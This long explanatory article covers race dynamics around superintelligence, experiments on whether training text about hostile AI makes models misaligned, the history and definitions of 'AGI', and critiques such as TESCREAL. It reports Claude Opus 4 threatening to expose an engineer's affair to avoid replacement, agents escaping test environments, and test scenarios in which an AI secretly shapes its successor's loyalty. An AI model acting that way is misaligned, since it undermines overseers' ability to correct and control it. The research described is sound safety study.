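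Anyone who believes in the first kind of growth has a strong reason to hurry. Vinge forecast in 1993 that people would do anything to be first because there was so much to gain. Chalmers had described two mechanisms, an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion, and Fisher and Severini suggest adding a "competition explosion". Unlike the other two, it needs no breakthrough in AI, because people compete over what they expect to happen.

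Even a cautious company can conclude that it should race to build superintelligence. Suppose it estimates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it gets there first, and a 20 percent chance if a careless rival does. If the rival will certainly go ahead, hurrying looks safer. But the rival can reason the same way, and once both cut their testing short, the risk might be 30 percent whoever wins.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early account of this danger in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race is hazardous even without an actual race, because it discourages careful discussion and can provoke the competition it describes. A real race would reward companies and states for neglecting safety and make conflict more likely, and it could give the winner too much power.

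The case for racing, however, rests on an unsupported assumption that the winner will control what it has built. If the first superintelligence would escape its makers, as premises 4 and 5 suggest, then coming first brings no benefit, and every competitor is better off if nobody builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with the word "anyone" in their title. People who race therefore accept the first three premises but expect the last two not to apply to their own side.

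### Did the argument start a race with China?

The argument's influence on government was clearest under President Biden. According to Transformer, three ideas spread among American policymakers after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was imminent, it would come suddenly, and whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration concluded that it had to keep China from getting AGI first, mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Jason Matheny, one of the officials involved in those restrictions, had researched existential risk at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed.

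Companies also found the story useful. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money for OpenAI. One official later decided the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

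But talk of a race doesn't depend on superintelligence. When Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 about falling behind China, he was defending innovation in areas such as facial recognition. President Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the prospect of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events have nearly disproved, yet the administration opened its 2025 AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance. Winning now means that the world runs on American chips and software. The rivalry would probably continue with a different goal if everyone stopped believing in superintelligence.

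China has also probably not been running the race that Washington imagined. Its main national plan for AI mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths towards general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to pool computing power, as a state-led effort would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba do say they want AGI, but their companies spend a fraction of what American companies spend.

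Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Transformer's writer on this research, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because states that act on it could make it true. There are already small signs of damage. When the American plan was released during a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer's writer had little to gain from this account, since the publication's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now renamed, and the article counts that foundation among those who shaped Biden's policy.

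The argument for racing also appears in warnings. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes American leaders who feel they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the scenario speculative science fiction. *AI 2027* is clearly meant as a caution, since racing leads to disaster in one of its two endings. However, a government reader who accepts its timeline without believing in the danger it describes could still take it as advice to hurry.

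### Chasing a fairy tale

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that pursuing superintelligence can do damage even if nobody ever reaches it. He wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, just after the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger. He thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and he dismisses the idea that models will reach superintelligence by improving themselves as a "trope" that futurists have peddled since the 1960s.

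He argues that people who think humanity's fate rests on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. As an example, he cites the attack on Hugging Face that summer, which he blames on OpenAI's eagerness to do well on a hacking test that it regarded as a milestone towards superintelligence. He compares the experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more such "cyber mayhem" and wants outsiders to intervene because he doubts that the companies can reform themselves.

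Newport's dismissal of self-improvement has become harder to defend since he wrote it. A month later, METR concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That falls well short of superintelligence, but it is evidence of a real feedback loop.

The charge of recklessness depends on motive rather than on that question, and the evidence about motive is thin. Newport relies on conversations with people connected to the companies, and he concedes that OpenAI's planned share listing may have created pressure for a good score. A reader pointed out under the essay that agents at Meta and agents running on the model Kimi K3 had also escaped from test environments, so two unusually ideological companies can't be the whole explanation. The same reader argued that developers have to test what unsupervised agents can do because rivals and criminals will use such agents anyway. That is a good reason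 to run the tests, but it doesn't justify leaving a route to the internet open.

Another reply from defenders of the warnings is that the same beliefs also lead people to demand a stop. The 2023 letter calling for a pause, the AI company employees' plea for a slowdown and the bill to ban superintelligence are all based on the danger. Newport wants to restrain the same companies as Coxon, for nearly opposite reasons.

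So far, though, the argument has done more to start AI companies than to slow them. It helped create three of the leading ones, while no leading company joined the 2023 pause and Congress has passed no ban. Laws and treaties take longer to create than start-ups, so this could change. Despair would make that less likely, because people who are sure that a treaty will fail have no reason to negotiate one. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei advises against believing that doom is inevitable, a belief he calls both false and self-fulfilling.

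### Hostile machines in the training data

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet (pretraining), then train it further to shape how it behaves as an assistant (post-training). The collection includes science fiction about murderous computers and essays that explain in detail how a superintelligence would deceive its makers. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, a blog post from March 2025, warned that a model that learns to predict articles about powerful AI with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals.

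Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with villains such as HAL 9000, about 9 percent of the collection. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented articles, stories and lectures about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

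The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival. In a question based on *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

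| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that existing talk about AI does some harm. It doesn't show which kind of talk is responsible, because the filter removed novels, product news and safety research together. The extra documents about bad behaviour had a much weaker effect. They added 6 points on the situations they described and nothing on the rest, and choosing at random would have scored 50 percent. After post-training, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may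 make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

Training on documents about good behaviour worked far better than silence, and the benefit lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had seen these documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

The effect looked much weaker in a larger model that had to do more than pick between two answers. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues used 230,000 of the same invented documents to train a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, after its pretraining but before it was trained to reason. One version trained on documents about good AI, another on documents about bad AI, and a third on no extra documents. On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions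 ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations, the first two behaved at least as well as the third, and the version trained on bad AI did best on one test. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that training on documents about AI failures of any kind may make it easier for a model to learn to avoid them, but they also note that the documents may have taught the models to recognise a test.

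### Better stories for Claude

In tests in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. A member of Anthropic's safety research staff said the exercise was meant to impress politicians with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

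*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that statement, is more careful. It concluded that the main fault was a gap in post-training. Claude's safety training had covered conversations but almost no situations in which it used tools on its own. In those situations, Claude apparently treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what AI characters usually do. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

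So the researchers generated stories about AIs that followed the principles Anthropic sets out for Claude, to give models better characters to fall back on. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training models on them before post-training significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger set, which mixed such stories with documents about the principles, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour on such tests to about zero.

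Good stories clearly helped, but that doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Nobody has retrained Claude without the bad stories, and Kutasov and colleagues say only that science fiction is the most likely source.

Later experiments found that small amounts of other training can outweigh this kind of reading. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for imaginary trade routes. One model was trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit cut that to 13 percent, though the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

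*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that stories can change how an AI assistant behaves even if they don't mention AI. In its 6,000 stories, a helpful person gave advice, and in 100 of them that person responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Assistants also picked up habits more easily from characters who resembled them. If this holds for pretraining, a novel about a kind adviser who turns on an ungrateful client might affect a chatbot more than a novel about a cold machine that hates people.

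### Should people stop publishing warnings?

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answered this complaint before the 2026 experiments. It argues that post-training matters far more than pretraining, and that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of human writing. It adds that if the effect proved serious, developers should filter their data, because nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing the danger.

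The experiments support most of this. Training on text about AI did affect the models' behaviour, but extra documents about bad behaviour did little lasting damage, and developers could do much more good by adding text of their own. The invented documents also made up about 1 percent of the training text, and the researchers wrote them around the test questions. No single book or open letter makes up nearly that much of the training text or matches the tests so closely. Developers can also filter out text with little loss of ability. The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' experiment scored, on average, only about one percentage point lower on seven ability tests. The company that trains a model chooses its training text, so it can leave out an essay without asking the author to withdraw it.

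The reassurance is weaker for the superintelligent systems that the warnings are about. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's concern that the problem could become much worse once models identify with superhuman AI, because people write far darker things about such machines than about chatbots. An assistant post-trained to behave like a helpful chatbot might then draw on different characters, and experiments on today's models can't rule this out.

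## How did the superintelligence argument shape the term AGI?

The superintelligence argument linked the term AGI to the belief that human-level AI is a threshold, after which machines improve themselves and people may lose control. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959, decades before the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. People who use the term have never agreed on what it means, but the name and most of the definitions owe more to researchers who were dissatisfied with AI that could do only one thing.

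### A term invented twice

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that two technologies could upset the military balance between great powers: molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build weapons and copies of themselves, and advanced artificial general intelligence. By the latter, Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. It didn't have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as it could do jobs such as running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle.

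Gubrud thought human weakness had slowed the Cold War arms race. People get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". A fully automated war machine would remove those limits.

The superintelligence argument comes up late in the paper. Gubrud cites Vinge for the idea that AI with human-level knowledge and reasoning could engineer its own improvement and set off an explosion of intelligence. He also gives a reason to expect machines to pass the human level without improving themselves. A machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would never need a break, would have instant access to databases, and could be copied without a 20-year education. Most of his warning about war would still apply if no intelligence explosion occurred.

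Gubrud's phrase didn't catch on. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the title seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought the phrase lacked "pizazz", as he says in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), but he found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

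Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing. Goertzel disliked the implication that all other AI was "weak", since the computer Deep Blue was a strong chess player. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the view that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Legg's phrase avoided both problems. Goertzel also liked its echo of the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he conceded that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means.

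### From goal to threshold

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted machines with the full range of human abilities. By the 1990s most researchers worked on single tasks, and Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. Someone who objected to this narrow focus could want a machine able to learn chess, law and cookery without expecting it to redesign itself.

The superintelligence argument gave human-level AI far more importance, because a machine that can do everything people do can also design AI. If an intelligence explosion follows, human-level AI is the last point at which people can easily change course. A chapter by Yudkowsky in Goertzel and Pennachin's book presents a version of this idea, discussing an AI built to understand and improve itself. Goertzel knew several of the people he approached, including Legg and the entrepreneur Peter Voss, from circles interested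 in the singularity.

The term was slow to reach the rest of the field. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, they noted that only a small minority of AI researchers used the label AGI. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions soon after that point, and the median answers were 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty. Müller and Bostrom were treating human-level AI as the point from which to time the arrival of superintelligence, but most respondents expected the transition to be long.

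OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, made the term more practical. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is about jobs and leaves out both self-improvement and the mind. But the same charter promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Companies don't normally help a rival finish a better product, and the promise makes sense only if AGI is a dangerous threshold that somebody will cross once.

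The companies have since shifted their aim from AGI to superintelligence. In December 2024 Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less, with a long gap between it and superintelligence. A month later he wrote that OpenAI was now aiming for superintelligence. Meta named a new division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team that November. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" because he thinks "AGI" carries too much science fiction baggage. If Altman is right about the long gap, AGI is no longer the point at which an intelligence explosion begins, and the term has lost most of the meaning it took from the superintelligence argument.

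### The seven movements in TESCREAL

In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres give a different account of how AGI became a goal. They trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their account as an explanation of how AGI came to dominate AI. The table is based on the summary in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*.

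| Movement | Central idea | People Gebru and Torres connect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | Max More; Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass people and transform history | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
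| Cosmism | Minds descended from ours should spread through space and remake it | Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | Yudkowsky, Tallinn |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Ord |
| Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the far future matter most | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord |

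Gebru and Torres claim that all seven movements descend from eugenics through transhumanism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first. Gebru and Torres doubt this, and treat the seven movements as the second wave's main example.

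Their evidence comes from the movements' own writings, from journalists' investigations of money and personal ties, and from histories of eugenics. They link the movements to the first wave of eugenics through Huxley, a biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

Globaia lists several of their examples of continuing prejudice. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. A 2002 paper by Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children, as an existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ. According to Carla Cremer, a former member of the movement, a candidate with an average IQ of 100 would have lost points.

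The link to AGI is the best documented. Goertzel, who popularized the term, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* and said he wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Gebru and Torres's list of wealthy backers also includes Thiel and Tallinn, who both invested in DeepMind. People from these movements clearly helped make AGI a goal that companies pursue.

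The link between the superintelligence argument and eugenics is weaker. I. J. Good made his argument almost thirty years before Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute, the first organised transhumanist group, and the argument does not depend on improving human beings. The movements adopted it, spread it and funded work on it, but they did not originate it.

Gebru and Torres infer four kinds of harm from the pursuit of AGI:

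- Companies build systems with no defined purpose, which nobody can test properly.
- The systems use huge amounts of energy and data, at the expense of people who are already disadvantaged.
- Companies avoid blame by describing their products as if they were people.
- Companies call this work "AI safety" while they release unsafe products and gain power.

The four harms do not depend on the history of eugenics. For example, a system that nobody can test is just as unsafe whether or not its builders know of Huxley. The next section, *Does treating AGI as the goal damage AI research?*, examines the complaint about testing.

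*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the history to AI safety research. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, it argues that the "humanity" safety researchers promise to save leaves out Black people and other marginalised groups. Researchers could look for evidence of this directly by checking whether safety programmes overlook dangers to those groups, whatever the programmes' intellectual origins.

### Does the label lump together people who disagree?

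The best-known reply is the writer Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label has one good use, revealing assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will kill people AI could have saved. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will become very strange very soon, and that intelligences descended from ours can spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything because both believe in elections and equal laws.

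Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Some people work on preventing engineered pandemics and donate a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people building AI hold none of these views, but still say that the ideologies drive the race. They have to explain how the same ideas can lead Andreessen to speed AI up and Yudkowsky to try to stop it.

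They could answer that the shared assumptions make AGI seem possible and supremely important but leave people to disagree about what to do next. This fits the previous section's account of how warnings about AGI helped start companies to build it. But under this answer, TESCREAL explains only why people pay attention to AGI, not why one person races to build it and another campaigns for a ban.

Brennan's other main argument is about ethics. Torres criticizes longtermists for reasoning that seems to justify sacrificing people alive today for trillions who might live later. Brennan answers that philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that there is little evidence of effective altruists acting on the extreme ones. They call refusing to follow an argument to a wild conclusion "getting off the crazy train". Caring about future people is ordinary, since most victims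 of climate change have not been born yet. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because someone who believes AI could drive humanity extinct within thirty years will worry about AI whatever they think of longtermism.

This agrees with what Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews, where few disagreements about existential risk came down to values. It is less convincing about funding, because a factual belief that AI is dangerous doesn't settle how to divide a budget between AI and malaria. The answer can also depend on how much weight a donor gives to future people.

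Brennan does not respond to the evidence about eugenics, and mostly discusses Torres's other writings. The essay ends by attributing Torres's criticism to a "complete rejection of technological progress". Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need ventilators. That is a fair question about Torres's proposals, but it has no bearing on whether Torres is right about where the pursuit of AGI came from. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, so on the most urgent policy question, Torres and Yudkowsky are closer to each other than to Andreessen.

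*Unsocial Intelligence* makes a scholarly version of the complaint about lumping, applied to the concept of AGI instead of the people who use it. It lists Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk treating what they criticise as more uniform than it is. If researchers mean different things by AGI, a criticism of one project may not apply to another.

### What an origin can show

Critics sometimes use the history of the term AGI to discredit research on alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some critics argue that TESCREAL's influence undermines the research's moral and intellectual legitimacy. That claim is separate from claims about the term's history.

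An idea's origin can't show that it is false. Galton founded eugenics, but he also pioneered correlation and regression, which researchers now use to show that hiring software discriminates. His views on race don't make those calculations wrong. Similarly, whether AI will speed up AI research depends on factors such as diminishing returns and the supply of chips, and Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society is not evidence about them.

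Knowing where an idea came from can still show that it has fewer independent supporters than it seems to. If a hundred people believe in an intelligence explosion because they all read the same few authors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion separately. An idea's origin can also suggest which assumptions to check. The history of IQ testing is a good reason to ask whether a definition of AGI treats intelligence as a single scale, a question Müller raises without mentioning eugenics.

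Goertzel's remark about the *g* factor shows a real connection between the term AGI and the tradition of ranking people by intelligence. But the *g* factor describes how people differ, while "general" in AGI distinguishes a system with a wide range of abilities from one with a narrow range. A person with a low IQ score can still cook, talk, navigate a city and learn a new job, which makes them far more general than Deep Blue. Goertzel also separates the generality of intelligence from its degree. Some people who promoted the concept of AGI did rank people by intelligence, but the concept doesn't require it.

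To show that eugenic ideas shape AGI today, one would have to find them in an AI company's current decisions about what to build, whom to hire or whose data to use. The scoring system at the Centre for Effective Altruism is the right sort of evidence because it shows an organisation recently judging people by IQ, but the Centre does not build AI. The Chinese executives who want AGI may have copied the goal from American companies, but rivalry and the hope of profit can keep the race going among people who never shared the original beliefs.

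### Five definitions and one model

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is one of the strongest AI models available to the public. Whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition.

Goertzel and Pennachin's book loosely describes AGI as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied complex problems, and can learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was made. In a chapter of the same book, Voss treats learning as the most important ability of a general intelligence. Such a system can in principle learn anything, and it learns by itself, in pursuit of its goals, building on what it has already learned.

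*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues, tries to replace such descriptions with a score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score has ten parts, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and long-term memory, each worth 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60 percent. Marcus, who rejects predictions of extinction, and Tallinn, who funds work to prevent it, are both co-authors, so people with different forecasts can accept the same definition.

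| Definition | What it requires | Is Fable 5.2 AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military job | No |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Solves varied problems, including new ones, with some self-understanding and self-control | Arguably yes |
| Voss | Learns anything by itself and keeps building on what it has learned | Probably not |
| OpenAI's charter | Works with high autonomy and outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No |
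| *A Definition of AGI* | Matches a well-educated adult in all ten areas | Probably not, though it may come close in several |

Fable does best on Goertzel and Pennachin's definition because the wording is loose. It can write software, discuss law and solve problems its developers never saw, and "a reasonable degree" of self-understanding is easy to meet. Voss's definition is harder to meet because Anthropic sells Fable as a fixed version. What Fable learns on a job survives mainly as notes it can reread, whereas a new employee gets steadily better at the work.

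Fable does not qualify as AGI under the charter, even ignoring nursing, building and other physical work, because it fell short of the staff standard on all of Epoch AI's own tasks. On the ten-part score, memory could again be the obstacle. GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories, and a model with the same fault would score only 90 percent even if it were perfect at everything else.

The ten-part score also borrows its categories from research on human intelligence, which causes a problem unrelated to eugenics. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few tests can predict a lot about a person. AI models are less consistent, as Epoch AI's comparison of Fable with GPT-6.2 Astra showed, so a model could score 100 percent and still be a worse colleague than you'd expect from its score.

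None of the five definitions requires a machine to improve itself. The superintelligence argument depends on premise 1, that AI becomes as good as people at designing AI, and a model could pass that threshold without being AGI. A machine that was excellent at AI research but couldn't drive a car or remember last week's meeting might start an intelligence explosion and still fail most of these definitions. A machine that did most office jobs well might be unable to do research. Someone who wants warning of an explosion should therefore watch AI research itself, and can ignore announcements that AGI has arrived.

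### Contracts and laws that use the term

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when that had happened. OpenAI also had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny that it had been achieved.

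A 2023 agreement, which the companies didn't disclose, solved this by defining AGI in terms of profit. According to documents that The Information reported on and Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but under this definition a machine that cured every disease would not be AGI if the cures were given away.

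In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so it would lose less from a declaration than before.

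The panel's verdict stopped mattering in April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft, the two companies with the most reason to define AGI precisely, made a new agreement that didn't depend on a definition. OpenAI (2026) stated that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same.

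Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also have depended on AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relays a report that Amazon would pay $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public. The terms were still under negotiation. GeekWire reports that the milestone was blacked out in the later filing, so the connection with AGI is speculation. OpenAI has since prepared to go public, and under the reported terms a public offering would release the $35 billion even without AGI.

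American law now uses the term too. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 set up a committee of senior defence officials to forecast and plan for the development of advanced AI, including AGI. The act never defines AGI, as Lawfare points out, so the committee will have to decide what the term covers. An earlier draft described it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", which could include Fable 5.2 or exclude every existing system, depending on how one reads "potential". According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

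## Does treating AGI as the goal damage AI research?

Several leading AI companies aim to build AGI or superintelligence, although AGI has no agreed definition. Some AI researchers think this is a bad goal for science, whether or not anyone reaches it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It is a position paper for ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, which means it argues for a view and need not report new experiments. Its 16 authors, who include researchers at Google, use "north-star goal" to mean a single distant aim that guides a whole field.

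### Six traps

The paper describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

People fall for an *illusion of consensus* when they assume that using the same word means they share a goal. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of AI researchers whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it. Fifty-one percent agreed, but some may have been thinking of software that does most office work and others of a machine that can do anything a person can. Researchers can work with conflicting definitions when they know about the conflict. Those who study fairness in algorithms, for example, have several conflicting mathematical definitions and can specify which one they mean.

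*Supercharging bad science* means a vague goal makes weak research look stronger. In one 2022 paper, researchers claimed that a model showed signs of "imagination" because it could link objects in a picture to the wider scene. To test that claim, they would have had to define imagination and state in advance which result would show that the model lacked it. Otherwise, almost any success can count as support. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that machine learning researchers often explore first and then present what they found as if they had set out to test it.

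The trap of *presuming value-neutrality* is to treat a decision about what matters as purely technical. *Unsocial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by three of the same authors, criticises a framework called Levels of AGI for leaving out physical tasks without explaining why, even though they are no harder to measure than mental ones. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed nearly the opposite test: a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee. A laboratory's choice between the two determines whether it builds software or robots.

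In a *goal lottery*, luck or rewards decide what researchers pursue. For decades, the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, while companies invested in expert systems, which follow rules supplied by human specialists. Neural networks recovered in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Today researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks, which bring prestige and money even when they are poor measures of how a system performs in real use. Chollet and colleagues tried to encourage a wider range of approaches with a set of puzzles called ARC, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it has become another benchmark to chase.

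*Generality debt* is named after technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. A developer who calls a system "general" can put off deciding what it has to do well. The word has at least eight meanings in machine learning, such as performing many tasks, being trainable for any task and coping with unfamiliar data. So-called holistic benchmarks combine many tests, but the tests don't always match what users need. A shop that wants software to answer customer complaints may learn little from the combined score.

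Finally, *normalized exclusion* means leaving communities or other disciplines out of decisions about what to build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite image recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault they say persisted more than eight years after its discovery in 2015.

These cases show that the traps are real, but few of them involve AGI. The image software was a narrow product, and the companies that backed expert systems were not pursuing AGI. The paper makes a good case that AI research has these faults, but a weaker one that the goal of AGI makes them worse. Someone could test the second claim by checking whether papers about AGI leave their key terms undefined more often than papers with narrower aims. Position papers rarely propose such tests. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, used a language model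 to classify 191 of them and found only one that stated what evidence would undermine its position.

### Better definitions or different goals?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals much more specifically. The field should pursue many goals by many approaches, for example by sharing computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. And more people should help choose the goals, including users, people the systems affect, experts from other disciplines and the workers who label training data.

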